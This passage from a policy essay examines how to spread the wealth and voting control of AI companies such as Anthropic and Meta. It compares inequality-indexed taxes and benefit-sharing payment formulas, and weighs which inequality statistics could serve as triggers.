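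Unlike Anthropic's founders, Zuckerberg would eventually lose control by giving shares away, because a Class B share generally becomes an ordinary share when it changes hands. He could part with roughly a third of his holding before falling below half the votes. A large enough tax payable in shares would therefore reduce both his wealth and his control of Meta. The same tax on Anthropic's founders would reduce only their wealth unless it also applied to the Class F share.

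Structures like these are becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

### From philanthropy to kill switches

Cash, public funds and share grants are only the middle of the scale of control that Trammell and Ho set out.

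| Proposal | What control citizens have |
| --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | None. Owners give because other owners expect it |
| Basic income | They elect politicians, who can tax and regulate companies in their country |
| Public fund | Their government also votes as a shareholder, wherever the company operates |
| Share grants | They vote as shareholders themselves |
| Share grants with "kill switches" | Each citizen owns particular machines and can redirect them, shut them down or destroy them |

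Trammell and Ho admit that the last proposal sounds cartoonish, and that badly designed switches on important infrastructure would be very dangerous. They include it because it would do what strikes do now. Workers can withdraw their labour if a government or an employer ignores them, but people whose labour was worth nothing would need something else to withdraw. At the other extreme, they think philanthropy is too fragile to rely on because a change of mood among the wealthy could end it, and they add that nobody seems to propose relying on it.

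If control is worth having, people could buy it with their basic income, for example by paying slightly more for voting shares. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons for the state to hand out capital instead.

Behavioural biases might lead people to save too little or invest badly, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. The American cash trial gives this some support, since recipients had no more wealth than the control group after three years of payments.

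If a few owners with fleets of autonomous drones could dominate everybody else, a family that keeps its shares in AI companies protects its neighbours as well as itself. Trammell and Ho compare this with the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects people who own no guns. Each family would get only a small part of the benefit, and the rest would be an externality, so families left to themselves would buy too little control.

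The remaining reason is economies of scale. One large fund has better access to private companies and can study a shareholder resolution once on behalf of millions of people.

These reasons support different policies. Non-voting shares that nobody could sell would address undersaving. Economies of scale favour a public fund over individual shares. Only the argument from externalities requires many people to hold voting shares, and it works only if their votes can change what a company does.

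### Whether wider ownership spreads control

Alon Brav, Matthew Cain and Jonathon Zytnick found in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (2022) that individual American investors cast only about 32% of their votes. Suppose a founder owns 25% of a company's shares, each share has one vote, and a share grant has spread the other 75% over millions of households. If the households vote at the usual rate, they cast votes for 24% of the shares, and the founder wins even if all of those votes go the other way.

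Few of them have much reason to do better, because someone with a $20,000 grant spread over hundreds of companies would have to read hundreds of proxy statements and would almost never change the result of a vote.

An index fund solves this by voting on its investors' behalf, but that moves control to the fund's managers. In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies. Granting every citizen index-fund units would increase that share.

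The 847 million Class N shares in Anthropic's benefit fund have no votes. They would generally gain votes if the fund gave them to outsiders, but those votes would be part of a 49.9% minority. Grants of Anthropic shares could therefore make people richer, but would give them no control as long as the founders stayed united.

A public fund can solve the turnout problem by voting as a block, but its weakness is that the government casts the votes. Senator Sanders's bill would put half of each AI company into such a fund. With half the votes, the fund could block anything, and with one ally it could pass anything. At Anthropic, even that would not work unless the law overrode the Class F share. The fear behind Trammell and Ho's scale is partly that a state might stop caring about citizens whose work it no longer needs. A public fund gives that state control of the AI, so it protects people from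 companies much better than from their government.

Norway limits this risk by capping its fund at 10% of the voting shares of any listed company. This cap also means the fund can be outvoted. In November 2025 it opposed a pay package for Elon Musk at Tesla that could be worth about a trillion dollars, but more than three-quarters of the votes cast were in favour.

Defenders of wide ownership can reasonably reply that households could pool their votes. If a citizens' association voted the shares of everyone who had not voted personally, the households in the earlier example would outvote the founder 75 to 25. Members who disliked its choices could vote for themselves or switch to another association, which is easier than switching governments.

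Citizens could also elect the trustees of a public fund directly, on a separate ballot from the one for the government. Long, staggered terms would stop a new president from replacing them all at once. Anthropic plans something similar for its own board after most of its founders have gone, with directors in three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. American pension funds already have some elected trustees. Members of CalPERS, which covers California's public employees, choose six of its thirteen board members.

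Turnout in CalPERS elections is very low, though, and AI companies that spend millions on congressional races would surely take an interest in electing trustees who could fire their chief executives. A fund could avoid trustees by polling citizens on big questions and splitting its votes in the same proportions, much as the Class F share does when Anthropic's founders disagree. That would make the fund harder to capture, but it would have much less influence than if it voted as a block.

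Pooling and elected trustees would probably make share grants and public funds a better check on AI companies than they are now. Neither would help at companies whose charters give someone else a majority of votes, so a legislature that wanted citizens to have control would have to set voting terms as well as ownership percentages in law.

### Control as a target of its own

Control of an AI company does not always go with ownership. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic but have no general votes, while the company's trustees own no stake and choose most of the board. A fall in the top 0.01%'s share of wealth would therefore be weak evidence that control of AI had spread, so anyone mainly concerned with control should measure it directly.

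It is less clear that control should be spread equally. Anthropic's structure is meant to protect its decisions from investors who want quick profits, and ten million shareholders living on dividends might also be impatient with a company that held back a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier, who calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", but a vote of the general public would be a gamble too. For a technology that could do great harm, the more useful goal is probably to stop any person or small group from acting unchecked, which requires several independent bodies that can block decisions.

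A few things are possible to count. One is the smallest number of people who could replace most of the directors.

| Company | Largest holder of votes or appointment rights | That holder's claim on profits | Fewest people who can replace a majority of the board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, 61% of votes | About 14% | One |
| Anthropic | Co-founders, 50.1% of general votes | About 10% | Three of the five trustees, if they decide by majority |
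| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director | About 26% | A majority of the foundation's board |

It is also useful to count the bodies that can halt a model's release and the people who sit on more than one of them, and to measure the share of revenue or computing power that depends on a single partner. The Banzhaf index is worth calculating where no one has a majority.

The gap between a holder's votes and claim on profits, which investors often watch, would be a bad target. For Anthropic's founders, the gap is now about 40 percentage points. If they gave away 80% of their shares, their claim on profits would fall to about 2% and the gap would widen to 48 points. One of the largest gifts in history would then count as a step backwards under a commitment to narrow the gap.

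All these counts depend on documents that private companies can keep secret. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because so little has to be public. In early October the agreement governing Anthropic's trust was still secret, and loops could only guess how shareholders might dissolve the trust. Anthropic published the agreement later that month, with its application to sell shares.

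## Turning a measure into a working rule

If a commitment pays according to a published figure, it matters who publishes it. In 2005 Argentina gave its creditors securities that paid extra in any year when the economy grew fast enough. In 2014 the government's own statistics office changed how it calculated GDP, growth for 2013 came out just below the threshold, and the government paid nothing. Investors sued in London, and in 2023 a judge ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion.

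The drafter of a benefit-sharing commitment should want a figure that is published regularly and promptly by a body with no stake in the result, and that changes little afterwards. The payer should be unable to manipulate it. If the figure will also be used to test success, it has to be one the payer can affect. These scores are rough judgements about American data.

| | Consumption | Income | Wealth | Voting control |
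| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular publication | Good (yearly) | Good (yearly) | Good (quarterly) | Fair (listed companies only) |
| Independent producer | Fair (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | Fair (Census Bureau, IRS) | Good (Federal Reserve) | Poor (the company itself) |
| Short delay | Fair (about nine months) | Fair for surveys, poor for tax data (about two years) | Good (under twelve weeks) | Good |
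| Small revisions | Poor for the top 10% | Poor for the top 1% | Fair | Good |
| Resistance to manipulation | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| One payer can affect it | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good |

Wealth figures come out fairly quickly and seem to be revised only modestly from one quarter to the next, even though private companies are hard to value. The Federal Reserve had published its figures for the first quarter of 2026 by June 18, according to *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. On June 16 CT Mirror (2026) reported that the top 1% held $55.9 trillion at the end of 2025, and two days later the Fed's release revised the end-of-2025 figure to $55.4 trillion. Revisions can be larger every three years, when a new household survey replaces the Fed's projections.

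The scores for independence could change. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. Federal Reserve governors have more legal protection, though he has tried to remove one of them too. This matters less for a company's pledge than it did in Argentina, because the company doesn't run the agency, but it would matter a lot for a law that required the government to pay.

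The last two criteria conflict. A company that cannot change the national top share of wealth cannot manipulate it either, so that measure is a safe trigger but almost useless as a test of the company's generosity. Voting control has the opposite problem, because a company can change it directly. If a company promised to make extra payments for as long as its founders held most of the votes, it could move those votes to a friendly trust the next day and stop paying, while the same people stayed in charge.

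### The Rising Tide Tax System

Economists and lawyers have tried to write inequality statistics into tax law before. The most detailed design, in the unfinished draft *The Rising Tide Tax System* (Burman, Shiller and colleagues, 2006), would have made income tax more progressive automatically whenever inequality rose.

One proposal for tying taxes to inequality uses the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10%, 20%, 30% and so on. Between 1979 and 2002, the share of after-tax income going to the poorest fifth of Americans fell from 6.8% to 5.1%, while the share going to the top 1% rose from 7.5% to 11.4%. Under the proposal, a legislature would pick a target curve, perhaps the current one, and each year the tax authority would look for the tax rates that brought after-tax incomes closest to it.

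The simplest way to turn a measure into a rule would be to list everybody's income and calculate the tax that puts each person exactly on the target curve. Burman and colleagues tried this on an invented country of ten people and got absurd results. One person's marginal tax rate (the tax on an extra dollar of income) was minus 1,400%, because that person earned barely more than the next one down and the target curve required a much larger gap. The richest person's rate was 93%. The researchers therefore kept the existing tax brackets, required that rates never fall as income rises, allowed a cash credit for every household, and accepted the closest fit to the target curve they could get.

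Burman and colleagues then asked what tax rates in 2002 would have undone the rise in inequality since 1979. In their simplified version of the tax code, the top rate would have had to go from 34.7% to 77%. Undoing only a sixteenth of the rise would have required a top rate of 41.6%. These figures assume that nobody changes their behaviour. When the model allowed people to report less income as rates went up, even a top rate of 69.5% left the top 1% with a share more than a third above its 1979 level. In that version, raising the rate above 75% brings in less money, so no rate could have undone the rise.

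They concluded that a country should index its tax system to inequality only partially. Under one-quarter indexing, for example, the system would offset a quarter of any rise in inequality.

They defended the system mostly as insurance. Nobody knows who will gain from the next thirty years of technology, so people who dislike risk should be willing to agree now that the winners will share with the losers. They also cite psychological experiments in which people made more generous choices about next year than about next week. Both arguments apply to AI, and the windfall clause relies on similar reasoning, since signing costs a company little while enormous profits are still unlikely.

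But insurance has to work in both directions. If inequality fell, taxes on the rich would fall and taxes on the poor would rise. A stock market crash could cause this during a recession, when poor families were losing work. Burman and colleagues suggested delaying the tax increases until the economy had recovered. A benefit-sharing commitment with a symmetric trigger would need a similar delay or a minimum payment.

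Statistics from tax returns also took about two years to appear, so the tax authority could not set this year's rates from this year's inequality. One solution was to collect an extra 1% of taxable income from everyone as an insurance premium and pay it back as rebates once the figures were available.

In *Better Insurance Against Inequality*, Shiller (2014) explained why he and his colleagues had held the paper back, giving up on the plan before Congress had to vote on it. They considered a top rate well over 75% "a political nonstarter" and expected a lot of tax avoidance.

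That year Burman offered the Senate Finance Committee a much milder version in *Policies to Support the Middle Class* (Burman 2014). American tax brackets already rise with inflation every year, so if prices go up 3%, all the thresholds do too, and the government forgoes some revenue. Burman proposed forgoing the same amount but sharing it out differently when inequality grew. The top thresholds might not move at all, while tax credits for low-paid workers and parents would rise by much more than 3%. No tax rate would change. The Tax Policy Center, which Burman directed, put the forgone revenue at over $200 billion a year by 2025.

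Congress did not adopt this version either. Shiller told the journalist Danny Vinik that Burman thought they should sell it as part of a compromise. If one party wants a law that the other thinks will increase inequality, the two can pass it with a clause that raises taxes if inequality rises. A party that expects no rise should have little reason to object to the clause. The same bargain could work for AI, for instance in a law that gave data centres faster permits.

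Burman and colleagues hoped that Congress would leave inequality indexing alone once it was in place, as it had mostly left inflation indexing alone since 1981. But in 2017 Congress switched inflation indexing to a price index that usually rises more slowly, which raises taxes a little each year without anyone voting for a tax rise. A legislature that disliked a benefit-sharing law could similarly keep the law but switch to an inequality statistic that usually rises more slowly.

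### The Brandeis tax

Ayres and Edlin (2011), in *Don't Tax the Rich. Tax Inequality Itself*, proposed a much simpler rule based on the average income of the top 1% divided by the income of the median household. They named this ratio after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice who believed that democracy could not survive great concentrations of wealth. It rose from 12.5 in 1980 to 36 in 2006. Whenever it went above 36, the IRS would add a tax bracket for the top 1%, with a rate just high enough to bring their average after-tax income back down to 36 times the median.

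Suppose the median household keeps $50,000 after tax, and the average household in the top 1% earns $2.86 million and keeps $2 million, which is 40 times as much. To bring that ratio down to the cap of 36, the IRS has to take another $200,000 per top household on average. The extra tax applies only to income above the level that puts someone in the top 1%, then about $330,000, so it applies to an average of $2.53 million per household. A rate of about 8% would raise the $200,000 if nobody changed their behavior in response. The cap applies to the group's average, so individuals could still earn a thousand times the median and keep most of it.

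Ayres and Edlin seem to have mixed two definitions of income. Their ratio of 36 looks like a pre-tax figure, but the cap applies to after-tax income. If the top 1% pay 30% of their income in tax and the median household pays 13%, a pre-tax ratio of 36 is an after-tax ratio of 29. The tax would then collect nothing until the pre-tax ratio reached about 45, though they had warned that a ratio of 40 or 50 would be bad for democracy.

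The statistician Andrew Gelman asked in a blog post, *A tax on inequality*, why anyone who thought the rich already had too much would set the cap at 36 instead of 20 or 15. Ayres and Edlin apparently replied in the comments that they would happily have less inequality, but chose 36 because a cap that would bind only in the future was easier to accept than a big immediate tax increase.

Congress didn't take up the idea. The political mood was probably enough to explain this, since even a small rise in top tax rates at the start of 2013 "took so much political energy", as a Freakonomics writer said. The available data were also out of date. Ayres and Edlin wanted the IRS to calculate the ratio for the previous year, but the newest figure they could find in December 2011 was for 2006.

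Their choice of measure is also odd for a tax meant to protect democracy from great fortunes. In a passage quoted in Beale's *Ian Ayres on the Brandeis Tax*, they defend the income of the top 1% as a good proxy for the political power of the very rich. But a founder with $20 billion of shares and a salary of $1 would not be in the top 1% by income, so the tax would have missed some of the largest fortunes.

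### A formula for a company

A company can't set tax rates, but it can let an inequality statistic decide how much of its profit it gives away. Suppose it agrees to pay 1% of its profit, plus 0.2 percentage points for each point by which the top 1%'s share of American wealth exceeds a baseline:

payment = profit × [1% + 0.2 × (top 1% share − baseline)]

The payment never falls below 1% of profit. With a baseline of 30%, a share of 35% would mean a payment of 2% of profit.

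The two careful academic estimates of the top 1%'s share in 2016 are 33.7%, from Smith, Zidar and Zwick, and 36.3%, from Saez and Zucman. These are the payments from a company with $100 billion in profit, first with the fixed 30% baseline and then with each series' own 1989 value as the baseline.

| Series | Share in 2016 | Payment, baseline 30% | Share in 1989 | Payment, 1989 baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
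| Smith and colleagues | 33.7% | $1.74 billion | 27.1% | $2.32 billion |
| Saez and Zucman | 36.3% | $2.26 billion | 28.6% | $2.54 billion |

With the fixed baseline, the company would owe 30% more under one series than under the other, but with the 1989 baseline the difference would be only 9%. The two teams disagree more about how much the rich own than about how much their share has grown, so a rule that uses the change since a past year avoids most of the dispute.

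Mixing series would be much worse. Suppose a lawyer used Smith and colleagues' 2016 figure of 33.7% as the baseline and then used the Federal Reserve's figures each year. The Fed's figure for the third quarter of 2025 was 31.7%, so the company would pay the minimum, as though wealth had become more equal. But in the Fed's own series, the share was close to its highest level since 1989.

Neither academic series would suit a real contract, because their producers don't update them on a fixed schedule. The Fed's series would, but its figures change from quarter to quarter. According to FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026), the share was 31.0% at the end of 2024, then 30.8%, 31.1% and 31.7% in the next three quarters. With a baseline of 30%, the same $100 billion profit would mean a payment of $1.16 billion if the contract used the lowest of these shares and $1.34 billion if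 it used the highest. Averaging all four gives $1.23 billion and avoids disputes over which quarter to use.

The contract also needs a rule for revisions. The US Treasury uses the price index as first published for its inflation-linked bonds and ignores later corrections. That is a little unfair to one side each time, but both sides know what they owe. Another option is to pay on the first figure and settle the difference after the next three-yearly survey, much as Burman and colleagues wanted to collect a premium first and send rebates later.

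Inequality has a fairly weak effect on the payment under this formula. Thomas Piketty's estimates, which use different methods from the Fed's, suggest that the richest 1% held nearly half of American wealth just before the Great Depression, according to the Kiowa County Press. Even if the Fed's figure reached 50%, the company would pay only 5% of its profit. The size of the profit would matter far more, and a company with no profit would pay nothing however unequal the country became.

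### One company and a national figure

The company's payments will not noticeably change the figure that sets them. At the end of 2025, American households had about $175 trillion in wealth, so lowering the top 1%'s share by one percentage point would have required moving about $1.75 trillion from the top 1% to other households. Anthropic's $70 billion benefit fund is one of the largest corporate gifts ever. If all of it came from the top 1%'s wealth and went to other households, the top 1%'s share would fall by 0.04 points. In the third quarter of 2025 alone, that share rose by 0.6 points, fifteen times as much.

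Most of the movement comes from the stock market. Bloomberg Government attributes the recent rise mainly to three good years for shares. FRED's *Total Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2025) shows that the group's total assets fell by about $840 billion in three months when share prices dropped in early 2025. A company that pledged at the start of that year to reduce wealth inequality could have announced success in the spring and would have had to admit failure by the autumn, without having caused either result.

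This is a problem for a success test, which is supposed to reflect what the company did, but not for a trigger. Drought insurance, for example, pays out according to rainfall, which the insurer can't affect either.

A company could instead promise a result more within its control, such as the share of its own increase in value that reaches the poorer half of households. Suppose its value rises by $700 billion, its fund receives $77 billion of that, and the fund passes $58 billion to households in the poorer half. The share is then 8%, and a crash in other companies' shares would not change it. The company could still inflate the number, for example by counting discounts on its own products as gifts, so an outside auditor would have to define what counts.

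It could also measure the effect on the people it pays. If the payments start in some randomly chosen counties two years before the others, researchers can compare the two groups, as OpenResearch did with its cash recipients. That costs more than looking up a Gini coefficient, but the Gini wouldn't show what effect the payments had.

A legislature is in a better position because it can tax the whole industry. Alaska's dividend lowered the state's income Gini by 0.02, a small but measurable change. Even there, Berman had to compare incomes with and without the dividend to isolate its effect, because oil prices and migration also change Alaska's Gini.

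### Whose inequality

The examples so far have used American figures. If AI took over call-centre work in the Philippines and the profits went to shareholders in California, the Philippine Gini might well fall, because call-centre workers earn more than most Filipinos. The top 1%'s share of American wealth would rise very slightly. The gap between the two countries would widen, but neither national figure would measure that.

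The inequality targets of the United Nations and the World Bank also mostly concern inequality within countries. Under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the incomes of the poorest 40% in each country should grow faster than the national average until 2030. In the example, the Philippines would move towards that target because the average would fall. The World Bank adopted a similar goal in 2013. In 2024 it also began tracking the number of countries with a Gini above 40 (on a scale of 0 to 100), and counted 49.

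The Bank's count mixes two kinds of data. Most surveys in Africa and Asia ask households what they consume, while those in rich countries and Latin America mostly ask about income. The five-household country has a Gini of 29 for consumption and 40 for income, so a slightly more unequal version of it would count as a high-inequality country if surveyed on income but a fairly equal one if surveyed on consumption. India is the clearest real case. Its 2022–23 consumption survey gave a Gini of about 25.5, one of the lowest in the world, while the World Inequality Database, which estimates income before tax, puts India's at about 62.

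Data from poor countries are also late and sometimes missing. The Indian government withheld the results of its 2017–18 consumption survey, so the country went eleven years without new official figures. A global Gini would therefore make a bad trigger. The windfall clause avoids this problem by using profits as a share of world output, which economists can estimate every year.

Whose inequality a rule counts affects who gets paid far more than whether it measures income or wealth. If Anthropic's $70 billion went equally to all Americans, each would get about $200. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) reports that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. If the money went only to them, each would get $100, which is at least 9% of what they live on in a year and would buy more than it does in America. The American poverty line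 for a single person is about $43 a day, while the line for extreme poverty is $3. A rule that paid the poorest half of humanity would exclude almost every American, including most who are homeless for part of the year but receive benefits.

A national commitment would tend to use income as its measure, because tax offices already collect income data, and would pay citizens through dividends, shares or a public fund. Consumption suits a global commitment better, because many of the world's poorest people grow part of their own food and have no payslip, and existing surveys mostly measure what they consume. A global commitment might also do better to count people below a consumption floor than to calculate a Gini coefficient, though revising the floor changes the count. When the World Bank raised its poverty line to $3 a day in 2025, the number of people counted as extremely poor rose by about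 125 million.

Political incentives favour the national version. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that governments are more likely to deal with inequality at home, where the incentives are stronger, and notes that past international benefit-sharing schemes have rarely reduced imbalances of power. Only a country's own voters can remove its legislature. A company with customers around the world has somewhat more reason to consider global inequality, though its regulators are mostly in Washington.

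Some governments may want other things more than money. Dennis and colleagues describe how AI's benefits can also be shared by providing computing power, data and skills, or by giving people access to AI systems. They list technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop and control AI for itself, as a separate reason for sharing. A computing centre in Nairobi might advance that aim a great deal without changing any inequality statistic.

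### Using more than one measure

A drafter could combine consumption, income and wealth instead of choosing one. Fisher and colleagues looked at all three for the same households and found that, since 1989, the share of resources going to households at the top on two or three measures had grown faster than the share going to those at the top on any one. Johnson and Fisher (2018), in *Inequality and mobility over the past half century*, add that the three together are informative about people's past, present and future well-being.

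A joint measure filters out some false alarms. For example, an engineer who sells ten years of shares at once is near the top by income that year but perhaps nowhere near it by consumption.

However, the joint measure does badly as a trigger on the criteria in the table. Its data come from a survey that the Fed runs every three years, and researchers have to estimate more than half of each household's consumption. No agency publishes it on a schedule. A single index that averaged the three would have a further fault, because a fall in consumption inequality could cancel a rise in wealth inequality and leave payments unchanged.

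Joint measures work better in a recipient rule. The lawyer who earns $220,000 and owes more than she owns is poor by wealth, and the pensioner with a $24,000 income and a $400,000 house is poor by income. A rule that pays anyone who is poor by either measure would pay them both, while a rule that requires people to be poor by both measures would pay neither and keep the money for someone like a warehouse worker with low pay and no savings. Australia's state pension works roughly the second way. Officials calculate a payment under an income test and another under an assets test, then pay the lower amount. But the assets test ignores the value of the home, so the pensioner would probably qualify there.

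Another method is to convert wealth into income. American universities do this when they count up to 5.64% of parents' assets each year as money available for fees. If a rule for households with incomes under $40,000 counted 5% of net worth as income, the pensioner's income would become $44,250, just over the limit. The founder with a $1 salary and $20 billion of shares would have an income of about $1 billion and no longer qualify for help. Fisher and colleagues object that wealth is more than a stream of income, because it also gives people security and something to leave to their children. That is true, but this rule only has to determine who gets a payment.

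A drafter could also use different measures to set the payment, choose who receives it, and judge whether it worked. Suppose the company with $100 billion of profit adopts the formula above, with a four-quarter average of the Fed's wealth figures and a baseline of 30%. It owes $1.23 billion. The money goes to households whose income plus 5% of net worth is below $40,000. The success test compares those households' spending and how often they fall behind on bills with the same measures for similar households that have not yet started to receive payments. If the company also wants to spread control, it needs a separate promise about voting terms, because this rule doesn't cover them.

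The rule has to measure something its payments can change. The hypothetical law paid cash to poor families but then checked the top 1%'s share of wealth, which was a poor match. This rule also pays cash, so it should measure things cash can change, such as how much people spend and whether they keep up with their bills.

The amounts are small, however. If 30 million households qualified, each would get about $41 a year, and no survey could detect the effect. At the same rate, the company would need a profit of about $2.4 trillion to pay each household $1,000. Payments could be larger if many companies signed. Alternatively, one company could pay $1,000 each to 1.23 million households, which would be enough for researchers to measure the effect, but someone would have to decide which of the 30 million to help, perhaps starting with people who had recently lost their jobs.
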